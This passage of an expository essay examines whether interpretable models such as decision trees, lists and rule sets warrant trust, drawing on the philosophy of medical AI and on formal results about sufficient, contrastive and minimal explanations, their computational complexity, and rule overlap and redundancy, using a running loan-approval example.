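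Rudin sees an advantage in the instability of decision trees because, when many different trees are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that is easiest to interpret. But if someone picks the most sensible-looking of a hundred equally accurate trees, it looks sensible because it was chosen for that, so its appearance is not independent evidence that the tree is right.

### From a readable model to one that deserves reliance

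Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretable machine learning* that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, but do not necessarily create trust and may lead to distrust. For instance, a loan officer who reads the points-based score can discover that an applicant in arrears may still get a loan. Refusing to use the score would then be an informed decision, which is what interpretability is meant to allow.

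The decision to trust may be a bad one, however. To get from "this model can be read" to "this model deserves reliance", a user needs several further premises:

- *The reader reads the model correctly.* An officer who grants a loan to someone in arrears because of the line "IF income THEN grant" has ignored the rule order. Experiments with people can measure such mistakes. Proofs and measurements on learned models can show whether the reasons people naturally read off are correct at all.
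- *The reader knows enough to spot errors.* Someone who knows nothing about lending may find a foolish rule perfectly reasonable. Researchers can test this by planting errors in a model and counting how many its intended users find.
- *The data and features are sound.* The records must describe the right people, and each feature must measure what its name suggests. Audits of the records can test this, as can comparisons of predictions with outcomes in new places and periods.
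- *The organisation runs the model as published.* Staff may enter the wrong values, or the software may contain a different version of the rules. Only records of the model in use can reveal this.

Short models leave less room for error when staff enter the data. Rudin points out that a risk score used in American courts needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. For the loan list, which has three features, the figure is about 3 per cent.

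Reading a model's rules can expose some faults in the data. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's illness. She says that an interpretable model, or even an added explanation, would have made the problem obvious. But researchers found this fault in a neural network, so finding it did not require an interpretable model. Reading also exposes only the faults that show up in the rules, and a rule about income looks the same whether or not the recorded incomes are correct.

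Suppose all these premises hold: the officer understands the loan list, finds it sensible, knows the data are clean and sees the bank apply the list exactly. The people it approves might still repay only 60 per cent of the time. Relying on the list therefore also requires evidence about outcomes, and some critics think this evidence can provide most of the justification.

### Tested accuracy as the basis of trust

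Medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Some medical ethicists conclude that careful testing matters more than explanation when causes are poorly understood. They would approve a model for specific uses, as regulators approve a drug, after trials had compared it with the alternatives.

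Some critics argue that insisting on readable models can lead to deaths. Suppose 1,000 people screened at a hospital have cancer, and a black box detects 950 of them while a readable model detects 930. The readable model misses 20 more cancers, so choosing it means more missed cancers overall unless doctors who can read it catch at least 20 that it missed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, report that several authors have called the priority given to interpretability a possible "lethal prejudice".

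The objection doesn't refute Rudin's conclusion, which applies only where a readable model performs as well as a black box. The two sides disagree about how often that happens. Rudin writes that she has not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box. Her critics are thinking of fields such as medical imaging, where her premise that readable models can be as accurate is weakest.

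Hatherley and colleagues answer the objection without assuming equal accuracy. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that a system clinicians refuse to use helps no one. This gives designers a practical reason to favour interpretability, but it does not show that the clinicians' preference is wise. If clinicians would trust a bad interpretable model as much as a good one, their greater willingness to use it could harm patients.

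Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the fullest account of trust based on reliability. They call it *computational reliabilism*: people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- comparison with known solutions and experimental data
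- checks that the results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model
- a record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

A hospital with good evidence of this kind could therefore trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, even if its staff didn't understand how the program works. But evidence from one hospital may not apply to another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an AI system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

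Their main argument against transparency is that it leads to a regress. If a second program is supposed to reveal how a black box works, users need a reason to believe the second program, and a third program would raise the same problem. This is a strong objection to added explanations, so it supports Rudin's first premise. It does not apply to the loan list, which displays its rules without a second program.

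Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether one can establish reliability without transparency. They say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. *Response to our reviewers* (2021) again presents their approach as an alternative to transparency, and adds that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. Their approach therefore still relies on two of the premises needed for trusting a readable model, an informed user and sound data, even when nobody can read the model.

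They also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction but weigh the risks differently. Both would face the same choice if the model were readable. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) calls some of these arguments compelling but argues that there are still reasons to fear black boxes.

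The strength of the case against black boxes may depend largely on whether a person makes the final decision. In a 2025 review of arguments about explainability in medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against every medical AI system that lacks explainability.

### Krishnan's question: what is interpretability for?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. If they treat interpretability as the goal, they may overlook other ways of getting what they want.

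A bank that wants to treat men and women with the same finances alike can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex and compare the decisions, without anyone reading the model. With access to the rules, a SAT solver could search all possible applications for a pair that gets different decisions, even in a set of 400 rules. A refused applicant who wants to contest the decision needs a correct reason for it instead. Krishnan advises stating the goal first and then choosing the method. Similarly, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem in healthcare to the extent that it may stop a model from working on new patients or make clinicians and machines worse at deciding together.

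Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of a decision from its justification. She compares giving the cause to answering a question about your reasons by describing how your neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper). A rule in a rule-based model shows only why the model refused a loan, though it can seem like a justification because "the applicant is in arrears" is the kind of thing people offer as a reason. The bank's justification would be that people in arrears seldom repay, and the evidence for that is in the loan records.

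A person who reads a model may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. The New York grid team found false assumptions this way. This advantage does not fit easily into Krishnan's scheme, but she allows for such benefits, since she says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

### When trust is warranted

The dispute becomes easier to settle once a user says what they are trusting the model to do, which Jacovi and colleagues call a *contract* in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning, when the user can follow and approve it, or from its observed behaviour, such as its results on test cases. Which of these is the better basis for trust depends on the contract.

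To check a contract that at least 95 per cent of approved applicants will repay, the bank needs records of outcomes. Suppose a recession cuts the repayment rate to 60 per cent. The text of the loan list stays the same, so an officer who trusts the model because they have read the list will trust it as much as before. That trust is unwarranted under the test of Jacovi and colleagues, because it does not depend on whether the model meets the contract.

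If the contract is that nobody in arrears will get a loan, a person can verify it by reading the first rule of the list. Tests on past applicants can't verify it, because an exception might not have turned up yet. A solver with access to the model could prove the same thing for the large rule set, even if nobody could understand the rules.

A third contract might be that officers can adjust the model's advice when they have information it does not use. An officer who learns that an applicant is about to lose their job needs to know whether the model has already taken this into account. Anyone who reads the loan list can see that it has not. Accuracy figures would not show this, so testing does not replace readability here.

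Trust in a model can be warranted without interpretability, because good test results can justify relying on a black box for a defined task. Interpretability is also not enough to warrant trust, because readers can misunderstand a model's rules, and the rules do not show how often the model is right. It helps when users read the rules accurately and know the subject, and it helps more with rejecting models than with approving them. A lender may be able to reject a loan model because one rule favours people in arrears, but would still need to test a model with no visible faults on real applicants before approving it.

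In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reject explanations by inspection but still see good reasons to use decision trees and lists, because computers can in practice find rigorous explanations for them efficiently. For the applicant with an income, a home and no arrears, a program would return "no arrears and income" instead of the rule that fired. The loan officer then has to rely on a second program, just as with an added explanation of a black box. Unlike that explanation, though, this one has an exact definition, so another program can check whether it guarantees the decision. The officer can also check this for a list with eight possible applicants.

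## Proofs about explanations read off trees and lists

A loan officer can check a program's explanation only if there is an exact definition of a correct explanation to check it against. Researchers who apply logic to machine learning have developed such definitions and can use them to prove statements about every possible decision tree or list, regardless of which algorithm learned it.

### Three definitions

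Let $\kappa(x)$ be the model's prediction for an input $x$. An applicant has the values $v_1, \dots, v_m$ for the $m$ features and receives the prediction $c = \kappa(v)$. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, start from the condition that makes a set $S$ of features a *sufficient explanation*:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(S):\quad \forall x\ \Big[\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in S} x_i=v_i\Big)\rightarrow \kappa(x)=c\Big].$$

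In words, every possible input that agrees with the applicant on the features in $S$ gets the same prediction. A *minimal sufficient explanation*, which the literature calls an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that has no feature to spare:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(S)\ \wedge\ \forall S'\subsetneq S\ \ \neg\,\mathrm{Suff}(S').$$

A *contrastive explanation* answers a different question, namely what would have to change for the prediction to change. It is a set $C$ of features for which

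$$\exists x\ \Big[\Big(\bigwedge_{i\notin C} x_i=v_i\Big)\wedge \kappa(x)\neq c\Big],$$

again with the requirement that no smaller part of $C$ would do. All features outside $C$ keep their values.

An explanation can be minimal without being the smallest. The points-based score grants a loan at 6 points or more. For an applicant with no arrears, an income, savings and a home, "no arrears and income" is worth 7 points and "income, savings and home" is worth 6. Both guarantee the loan, and neither does so if any feature is removed, so both are minimal, although the second is longer.

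Sufficient and contrastive explanations determine each other. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of every set in the collection. The minimal sufficient explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. *No silver bullet* credits the proof to 2020 work building on a 1987 result by Reiter about inconsistent formulas.

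A sufficient set $S$ and a contrastive set $C$ must share a feature, because otherwise someone could change the prediction by changing $C$ while leaving $S$ alone, and $S$ would not guarantee the prediction. If instead $S$ shared a feature with every contrastive explanation but were not sufficient, some input would agree with the applicant on $S$ and get a different prediction. The features on which that input differs would all lie outside $S$, and they would include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with $S$, which contradicts the assumption. A similar argument proves the reverse.

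The loan list shows the relation at work for three applicants, all of whom own a home:

| Applicant | Decision | Rule that fires | Minimal sufficient explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrears, income | Grant | Income and home | {arrears, income} | {arrears} and {income} |
| Arrears, no income | Refuse | Arrears | {arrears} and {income} | {arrears, income} |
| No arrears, no income | Refuse | Default | {income} | {income} |

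For the applicant who has arrears and no income, either fact alone guarantees a refusal, so this person would have to change both to get a loan.

The definitions depend only on the model's predictions. The loan list, the loan tree and the small loan set make the same decisions, so each applicant has the same minimal sufficient explanations under all three. A reader would find a different reason for the same loan in each, because they use different notation.

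### Dropping features one at a time

A simple algorithm finds a minimal sufficient explanation:

1. Start with all the features. This set is always sufficient, because only an identical applicant agrees on everything.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the set would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, remove the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

For the applicant with no arrears, an income and a home, the first condition to test is "home". Applicants with an income and no arrears get the loan under line 2 if they own a home and under line 3 if they don't, so "home" can be dropped. Dropping "no arrears" as well would leave only "income", and an applicant with an income and arrears is refused, so "no arrears" must stay. "Income" must stay too, because someone with no arrears and no income falls through to the default. After these three checks,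 the explanation is "no arrears and income".

One pass through the features is enough. If a set of features is not sufficient, none of its subsets is, so a feature that could not be removed early on cannot become removable later. But the order in which features are tried can change the explanation. For the refused applicant with arrears and no income, trying to remove arrears first leaves "no income" as the explanation, while trying to remove income first leaves "arrears".

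How long this takes depends on the check in step 2. For a decision tree, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) describes a quick check that removes every branch that conflicts with the applicant's value for a feature in the set, then tests whether all the remaining leaves have the same prediction. A tree with 500 nodes and 30 features needs at most 30 such checks, or about 15,000 node visits. For a list, a program can use a SAT solver to search for an input that matches the applicant on the features in the set but gets a different prediction. If there is none, the set is sufficient.

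### What the rule that fired leaves out

The reason read off line 2 of the loan list, "income and home", is not sufficient, because arrears would reverse the decision. A defender of the list could reply that a rule should be read with its place in the order, so line 2 means "income and home, given that line 1 did not fire". *No silver bullet* gives a procedure based on this reading that a person could follow by hand. The person takes all the features in the rule that fired and then, for each earlier rule with a different prediction, adds the first feature on which the applicant fails that rule. Holding these features fixed prevents every earlier rule that could change the decision from firing, so the resulting reason is always sufficient.

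On the loan list, the procedure adds arrears to income and home. The explanation is now correct, but it has three features when two would be enough. To see that the home is irrelevant, the officer has to look at line 3, which comes after the rule that fired and grants the same loans with no condition about a home. A person who wants a minimal explanation therefore has to consider the rules both before and after the one that fired.

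Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a six-feature example with the same pattern. The rule that fires mentions features 2, 4 and 6, but these don't fully explain the decision, because an earlier rule would take over if features 1 and 3 both changed. Adding feature 3 fixes this, and feature 2 can then be dropped, so the correct and minimal explanation is features 3, 4 and 6. When the default rule makes the decision, it has no conditions to use as a starting point for an explanation.

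### Tree paths are correct but can be padded

Reading an explanation off a decision tree is safer. The natural explanation is the path from the first question to the prediction, and it is always sufficient, because any input that meets all the conditions on the path reaches the same leaf and gets the same prediction.

The proof assumes that every input follows exactly one path, but some published trees are built incorrectly. Izza and colleagues cite trees with paths that no input can follow, because their conditions contradict each other, and a textbook tree in which some inputs reach a dead end. A simple program can find and remove the impossible paths. In a properly built tree, a reason read off a path is never false.

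A path may, however, contain far more than the reason. Suppose a charity helps anyone who meets at least one of $m$ conditions, and uses this tree:

```
x1?
  yes -> help
  no  -> x2?
           yes -> help
           no  -> ...
                    xm?
                      yes -> help
                      no  -> refuse
```

A person who meets only the last condition, $x_m$, follows a path with the $m$ literals "not $x_1$, not $x_2$, …, and $x_m$". But meeting $x_m$ guarantees help whatever the other answers are, so $\{x_m\}$ is sufficient. It is also minimal, because the empty set would be sufficient only if the charity helped everyone. With 20 conditions, 19 of the 20 literals on the path are *redundant*, meaning that the remaining literal guarantees the prediction without them. Since $m$ can be any number, the number of redundant literals has no upper limit.

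Asking the questions in a different order does not help. In any tree that makes these decisions, the path for a person who meets no condition must test all $m$ of them, because a single "yes" would change the outcome. If this person's answer to the last question were "yes" instead, the path would be just as long, but that one feature would be enough to explain the outcome. The problem therefore comes from the tree format, not from a poor learning algorithm. Izza and colleagues prove more generally that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have paths arbitrarily longer than the explanations they contain.

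*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), by the same three researchers, notes that the case with two features appears in a textbook by Z.-H. Zhou. Zhou's tree separates crosses from circles by testing whether $y > 0.73$ and, if not, whether $x > 0.64$. One of its three paths has a redundant condition. The paper names $x$ as the irrelevant feature on that path, but its findings about the other two paths imply that it is $y$.

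Padding can also be much harder to see than in these examples. Rudin and two colleagues built a tool that searches for optimal sparse trees, the kind of search she recommends over greedy methods. One of its trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards by testing whether particular squares hold an X. For one board, the path tests five squares: the middle, three corners and finally the top right. *No silver bullet* keeps an X in the bottom-right and top-right squares and lists all eight ways of filling in the other three, and the prediction is the same every time. Those two squares are enough to determine the prediction, so the other three tests are padding, even though the whole tree was kept small. Few people would notice this from the tree.

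Few functions can be represented by a decision tree with no redundant literals in its paths. The smallest tree for the loan decisions tests for arrears and then, if there are none, for income. In its path "no arrears, no income, so refuse", the literal "no arrears" is redundant because having no income is enough for a refusal. Testing for income first only moves the redundancy to another path. Both reasons for refusal can apply to the same applicant, but each applicant follows only one path through the tree, so one of the refusal paths needs an extra condition to exclude applicants covered by the other.

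Izza and colleagues prove that a tree without redundant literals must correspond to a set of rules that never overlap and contain no unnecessary conditions. A function that is true when exactly one of two features is present has such a tree, because the result always depends on both features. They argue that real data are very unlikely to produce functions of this kind.

Padding can distract or mislead readers even though every padded path is true. Izza and colleagues worry that a physician who reads unnecessary conditions may fail to focus on the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis. In the loan tree, a successful applicant who reads "home, no arrears and income" may conclude that owning a home helped, when it made no difference.

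### How hard the explanations are to compute

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed that one kind of model is more interpretable than another, for a given question about its predictions, if the question takes less computation to answer. Ordyniak and colleagues extended the comparison to lists and sets. In the table, "fast" means the question can be answered in *polynomial time*, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless a widely held assumption, such as P ≠ NP, is false. The column for lists also applies to decision sets in which rules never conflict.

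| Question about one prediction | Decision tree | Decision list | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| What is a minimal sufficient explanation? | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| What is the smallest sufficient explanation? | Hard | Hard | Fast |
| What is the smallest change that alters the prediction? | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

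These results partly support the traditional view of trees. Barceló and colleagues did not study minimal sufficient explanations, but they show that the other four questions in the table are hard for neural networks, and that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder for a network than for a tree. Trees and linear scores do better than networks, but neither is better than the other overall. The smallest explanation is easier to find for a score, because a program can take the largest contributions first. Counting is easier in a tree, where a program can add up counts from the leaves to the root.

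The smallest explanation of a tree's prediction is hard to find because there may be many minimal ones, and dropping features in one order produces only one of them. A proof by Ordyniak and colleagues relates the task to the well-known puzzle of choosing the fewest people so that every committee on a list has at least one of them. The proof uses a tree with one yes/no feature for each person, which predicts "yes" only if the people marked "yes" are exactly the members of one committee. The tree predicts "no" when every answer is "no". To guarantee that prediction, an explanation must fix at least one member of every committee at "no". The smallest explanation is therefore a solution to the puzzle, which is NP-hard.

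If the explanation is known to be short, trying every possibility is often practical. With 30 features, there are only 4,526 sets of at most three features, and a program can quickly check each one against a tree.

### Why lists are harder than trees

Lists are harder to explain than trees, even though a list of short rules looks simpler. Ordyniak and colleagues call this contrast perhaps the most striking of their findings. It arises because each path in a tree contains every condition needed to reach its prediction, whereas a rule in a list applies only if all the earlier rules fail, and they may fail in a great many ways.

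The simplest question that exposes the difficulty is whether a list's prediction can change at all. For example, an applicant who has been turned down may want to know whether the list would approve anyone. *No silver bullet* proves that this question is *NP-complete*, which means that it is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer. Here, the computer does so by running the proposed input through the list.

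For the hard half, start from the problem that SAT solvers address. A formula consists of *clauses* joined by AND, and each clause joins a few literals by OR. The question is whether any input makes every clause true. Here is a formula with three clauses:

$$(a \vee b)\ \wedge\ (\neg a \vee c)\ \wedge\ (\neg b \vee \neg c)$$

Turn each clause into a rule that refuses whenever the clause is false, and grant everything else:

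1. IF not a AND not b THEN refuse
2. IF a AND not c THEN refuse
3. IF b AND c THEN refuse
4. ELSE grant

The list grants a loan to exactly those inputs that make the whole formula true. If the list refuses an input, such as "no" for all three features, that prediction can change only if some other input gets a loan. Anyone who can answer the question about the list can therefore also solve the formula. Here the answer is yes, and changing $b$ alone is enough. But the same translation works for formulas with thousands of clauses, and no known method is fast on all of them. A similar construction by Ordyniak and colleagues shows that the problem remains hard even if no rule has more than three literals.

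The construction also shows why a minimal sufficient explanation is hard to find. If no input satisfies the formula, the list refuses everyone, so the only minimal explanation is the empty set, meaning that nothing about the applicant affected the decision. If some input satisfies the formula, the empty set is not sufficient. A program that could always find a minimal explanation quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether the formula can be satisfied. The result applies to decision sets as well, because all the rules refuse and their order doesn't matter.

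This kind of list has the same form as Rudin's lending model, in which any rule that fires guarantees a refusal. The lender can easily read off a correct reason for a refusal, but the fewest changes that would lead to approval may be hard to compute. Suppose every rule lists only bad signs, such as missed payments. An applicant without any bad signs gets the loan, so a refusal can always be reversed in principle. But an applicant who shows every sign on the lender's list must remove at least one from each rule, and finding the fewest to remove is the committee puzzle again.

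### Does hardness matter for a short list?

NP-hardness describes how the work grows as models get larger, so it does not matter for the loan list, whose eight possible applicants anyone can check by hand. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case, and suggest looking for features of a model that better predict how hard it is to interpret in practice.

Ordyniak and colleagues identify some of these features. All the explanations in the table's first four rows become manageable for lists with few rules, even if the rules are long. Finding the smallest change is also manageable when the rules are short and the change involves few features. Their algorithm picks a rule with the desired prediction, then blocks any earlier rule that would apply first, trying each feature that could block it. If no rule has more than three literals and the change involves at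 most two features, the algorithm tries at most nine combinations for each rule it picks.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude from the hardness results that people cannot realistically be expected to find these answers by inspection. That is persuasive for a list of several hundred rules. The hardness results do not show this for a list of five or ten, where the argument relies on worked examples and on their judgement that an average reader would miss the minimal answer. That judgement may well be right, but a proof cannot establish what readers would miss.

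They also conjecture that every fixed procedure for finding explanations by hand will include redundant features on some list. If P ≠ NP, this follows from the hardness result for procedures that remain fast as lists grow, because any such procedure must give an explanation that is either redundant or wrong on some list. But that list might be one that no bank would use.

Computers can check explanations of trees and lists faster than the theory might suggest. In the experiments reported in *No silver bullet*, a SAT solver took only a small fraction of a second per prediction. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *EXPLAINER* that the tree-based models in this research are often of moderate size and that SAT solvers have explained them successfully. The hardness results are therefore a weak argument against using lists with a program that explains them, though a stronger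 one against expecting readers to do without the program.

### Inputs that cannot occur

A sufficient explanation has to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no applicant could have. If a model has the features "over 40" and "over 60", the definition also covers people who are over 60 but not over 40. An explanation may therefore include a condition only to exclude these impossible people.

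This can even decide whether an explanation counts as correct. Suppose the bank's form records a home as owned only if the applicant has no overdue debts, so no applicant can be recorded with both a home and arrears. The reason an officer reads off line 2, "income and home", then guarantees the loan, because the only applicant who could disprove it would have an income, a home and arrears.

The definition can take account of this. Let $K(x)$ say that $x$ satisfies the *background knowledge*, meaning the constraints on which combinations are possible. A set $S$ is then sufficient if

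$$\forall x\ \Big[\Big(K(x)\wedge\bigwedge_{i\in S} x_i=v_i\Big)\rightarrow \kappa(x)=c\Big].$$

With fewer inputs to cover, every set that was sufficient remains sufficient, and other sets may become sufficient too. For the applicant with an income, a home and no arrears, "income and home" becomes a minimal sufficient explanation alongside "no arrears and income".

This repair requires more computation because, for a tree, the program must now check whether any possible input reaches the remaining leaves, as well as what those leaves predict. If the constraints are complicated, checking whether an input can reach a leaf is itself a problem for a SAT solver. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies how much computation is needed under a related restriction, in which explanations concern only inputs from the data distribution.

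Someone also has to supply constraints that are true. A bank can safely assume that nobody over 60 is under 40, but if it assumes that no homeowner has arrears because none in its past records did, the next applicant may be the first. If the bank changes its form to record all homes, "income and home" stops being a correct explanation even though no rule in the list has changed. A cautious bank would therefore use only constraints that follow from the meaning of the features, and accept somewhat longer explanations.

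### Whether people need a minimal explanation

Minimality is the most debatable part of the standard. For the earlier applicant, who has arrears and no income, "You are in arrears" is a sufficient and minimal explanation of the refusal. But it is poor advice, because if the applicant pays off the debt and applies again, the bank will refuse again for lack of income.

The contrastive explanation, "arrears and income", would have been more useful to this applicant. So would a list of both minimal sufficient explanations, from which the contrastive one follows by the hitting-set relation. The formal approach can produce either, but somebody has to know which question the applicant is asking. A contrastive explanation can also be useless as advice, for example if it includes age, which the applicant can't change.

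A prediction can have several minimal explanations, and logic alone does not determine which to give. A person still has to choose, but two tools make that choice explicit. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses a method in which the programmer states the problem as logical rules and a solver lists the solutions. The method can list all the explanations of a prediction and take account of a user's preferences. Arenas and colleagues hold that no single kind of explanation suits all users and applications, so they designed a language in which a user can define what makes one explanation better than another. They prove that, for trees, a program can find a best explanation with a manageable number of calls to a SAT solver.

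A minimal explanation may also be too long to be useful. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge this and point to work on explanations that hold for most inputs instead of all. For trees, the counting result of Barceló and colleagues makes it easy to calculate how often a shorter reason would be right. In the loan tree, only two of the four possible applicants with an income get a loan, so "income" alone is not a good enough reason. But this calculation weights every combination of features equally. If only 2 per cent of the bank's applicants with an income have arrears, "income" will be right for 98 per cent of them.

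There can be good reasons to prefer a longer explanation. An auditor may want the whole path because it records every test the tree applied, including those that made no difference, and readers may find a fuller account more convincing. These reasons are compatible with requiring explanations to be sufficient. Adding "and you own a home" to "no arrears and income" leaves a true statement about who gets a loan. But if "you own a home" replaces "no arrears", the statement becomes false, and an applicant with an income, a home and arrears who relied on it would be refused.

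## Proofs about rule sets whose rules conflict or repeat

People can read each rule of a decision set by itself only if the rules never contradict each other. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) argued that people can read the rules separately because they have no order, which seems to avoid the difficulty that makes lists hard to explain. Siala and colleagues worked out conditions under which a rule that fires explains the decision, and checks that a program can run on any rule set.

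### Two rules, one applicant

Suppose a bank has these two rules:

- IF income AND home THEN grant
- IF arrears THEN refuse

An applicant with an income, a home and arrears satisfies both rules. The first rule would explain a loan and the second a refusal, so neither explains the outcome until the bank adds a way to break ties. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues broke ties by following the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. This score is high when a rule is usually right and covers most of the cases with the outcome it predicts.

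The conflict also undermines explanations for applicants who match only one rule. If the refusal rule takes precedence, "income and home" is not a sufficient reason for a loan, just as in the loan list. The tie-break in effect orders the rules. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) makes this criticism of most methods described as learning unordered rules. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) accounts for overlaps during learning instead of resolving them afterwards.

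Two rules *overlap* if some possible input satisfies both. The overlap is *negative* if they predict different outcomes and *positive* if they predict the same one. Positive overlap does no harm to explanations, since it only means that two rules support the same decision. If $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the conditions of two rules and $K$ is the background knowledge about which inputs are possible, the rules overlap exactly when a SAT solver can satisfy

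$$K \wedge L_i \wedge L_j.$$

An applicant with all three features satisfies the formula for the bank's two rules. If the bank's form records a home only for people without overdue debts, no such applicant can exist, so the rules don't conflict.

If all features are yes/no and no background knowledge links them, a person can check by eye whether two rules can fire on the same input. They can unless one requires a feature that the other excludes, so rules about entirely different features always overlap. A rule with few conditions is therefore easy to read but can overlap with more of the other rules.

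Lakkaraju and colleagues show how readable decision sets are with an example that contains such a conflict. One rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index exceeds a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index above the threshold meets the conditions of both rules.

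### Checking every pair

To find all negative overlaps in a rule set, Siala and colleagues use a simple algorithm:

1. Group the rules by the outcome they predict.
2. Take every pair of rules from different groups.
3. Ask a SAT solver whether any possible input satisfies both rules, and record the pair if one does.

Checking pairs is enough, because if several rules disagree about an input, at least two of them conflict with each other. For $n$ rules, the running time is at most proportional to $n^2$ times the time the slowest check takes. If the large set of 400 rules has 200 for granting and 200 for refusing, the algorithm makes 40,000 checks. Each check involves only two rules and the background knowledge, so it is usually easy, but complicated background knowledge could make it hard.

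The solver can also determine whether the default rule is ever needed. It is needed exactly when some possible input satisfies none of the $r$ other rules:

$$K \wedge \neg L_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg L_r.$$

In the two-rule set, an applicant with an income but no home and no arrears satisfies this formula. The check takes only one call to the solver, but that call involves every rule at once. Even without background knowledge, the check can be as hard as any SAT problem because rules can encode any formula, which is also why lists are hard to explain.

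### Conflicts missing from the training data

Lakkaraju and colleagues were the first to make overlap part of the measure of interpretability for rule sets, but they defined it differently. In their definition, $\mathrm{cover}(r)$ is the set of cases in the data that satisfy rule $r$, and

$$\mathrm{overlap}(r,r')=\mathrm{cover}(r)\cap\mathrm{cover}(r').$$

They computed overlap on the training data. If none of a bank's 1,000 past applicants had an income, a home and arrears together, the computed overlap between its two rules would be empty, even though the next applicant could have all three. *No silver bullet* traces this criticism to *A SAT-Based Approach to Learn Explainable Decision Sets* (2018), which proposed learning methods with stronger guarantees against overlap.

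More data is of limited help. The largest data set that Lakkaraju and colleagues used had about 150,000 patients. Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion possible inputs, so a data set of that size could contain at most about one in 7,000 of them.

Their method does not rule out conflicts within the training data either. It scores each candidate set using seven weighted terms, one of which falls with every training case that two disagreeing rules both cover. Better accuracy or fewer rules can make up for that loss. In their experiments, between 14 and 22 per cent of cases needed either the tie-break or the default.

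If a combination is missing from the data because it is impossible, the conflict doesn't matter. Siala and colleagues list the impossible combinations in the background knowledge and check all the others. The training-data measure still helps estimate how often the tie-break will matter among similar applicants, but it can't prove that a reason is sufficient.

### Rules that repeat others

Siala and colleagues call two decision sets *equivalent* if they have the same default rule and, for each outcome, the rules that predict it cover the same possible inputs. A rule is *redundant* if deleting it leaves an equivalent set. This is the case when other rules with the same prediction already cover everything it covers. If those other rules have conditions $L_{i_1},\dots,L_{i_z}$, then rule $i$ is redundant exactly when the solver cannot satisfy

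$$K\wedge L_i\wedge\neg L_{i_1}\wedge\dots\wedge\neg L_{i_z}.$$

Several rules can jointly make another redundant:

- IF no arrears AND income THEN grant
- IF no arrears AND income AND home THEN grant
- IF no arrears AND income AND no home THEN grant

The second and third rules together cover everything the first does, so a program that tests the first rule before the others will delete it and keep the two longer ones. If the program starts with the second rule, it will delete that rule and then the third, leaving only the shorter first rule. Siala and colleagues note that the order of deletion can affect the result.

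Deleting a redundant rule is guaranteed to preserve the decisions only if there is no negative overlap. Suppose the majority of the rules that fire decides, a tie means refusal, and the bank has these rules:

- IF income THEN grant
- IF income AND home THEN grant
- IF arrears THEN refuse

The second rule is redundant because the first covers the same applicants. But for an applicant with all three features, the count is two to one for granting. Without the second rule, the count is one to one and the bank refuses.

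### Literals that a rule does not need

A literal is redundant if deleting it from its rule leaves an equivalent set of rules. Without the literal, the rule also fires on inputs that meet its other conditions but not that one. This doesn't change what the rules cover if no such inputs are possible, which Siala and colleagues call *local* redundancy, or if other rules with the same prediction already cover them, which they call *global* redundancy. They prove that these are the only two cases.

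Their example has six yes/no features, called $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, $f$ and $w$, and three rules:

1. IF a AND b THEN outcome 1
2. IF a AND w THEN outcome 1
3. IF c AND d AND f THEN outcome 2

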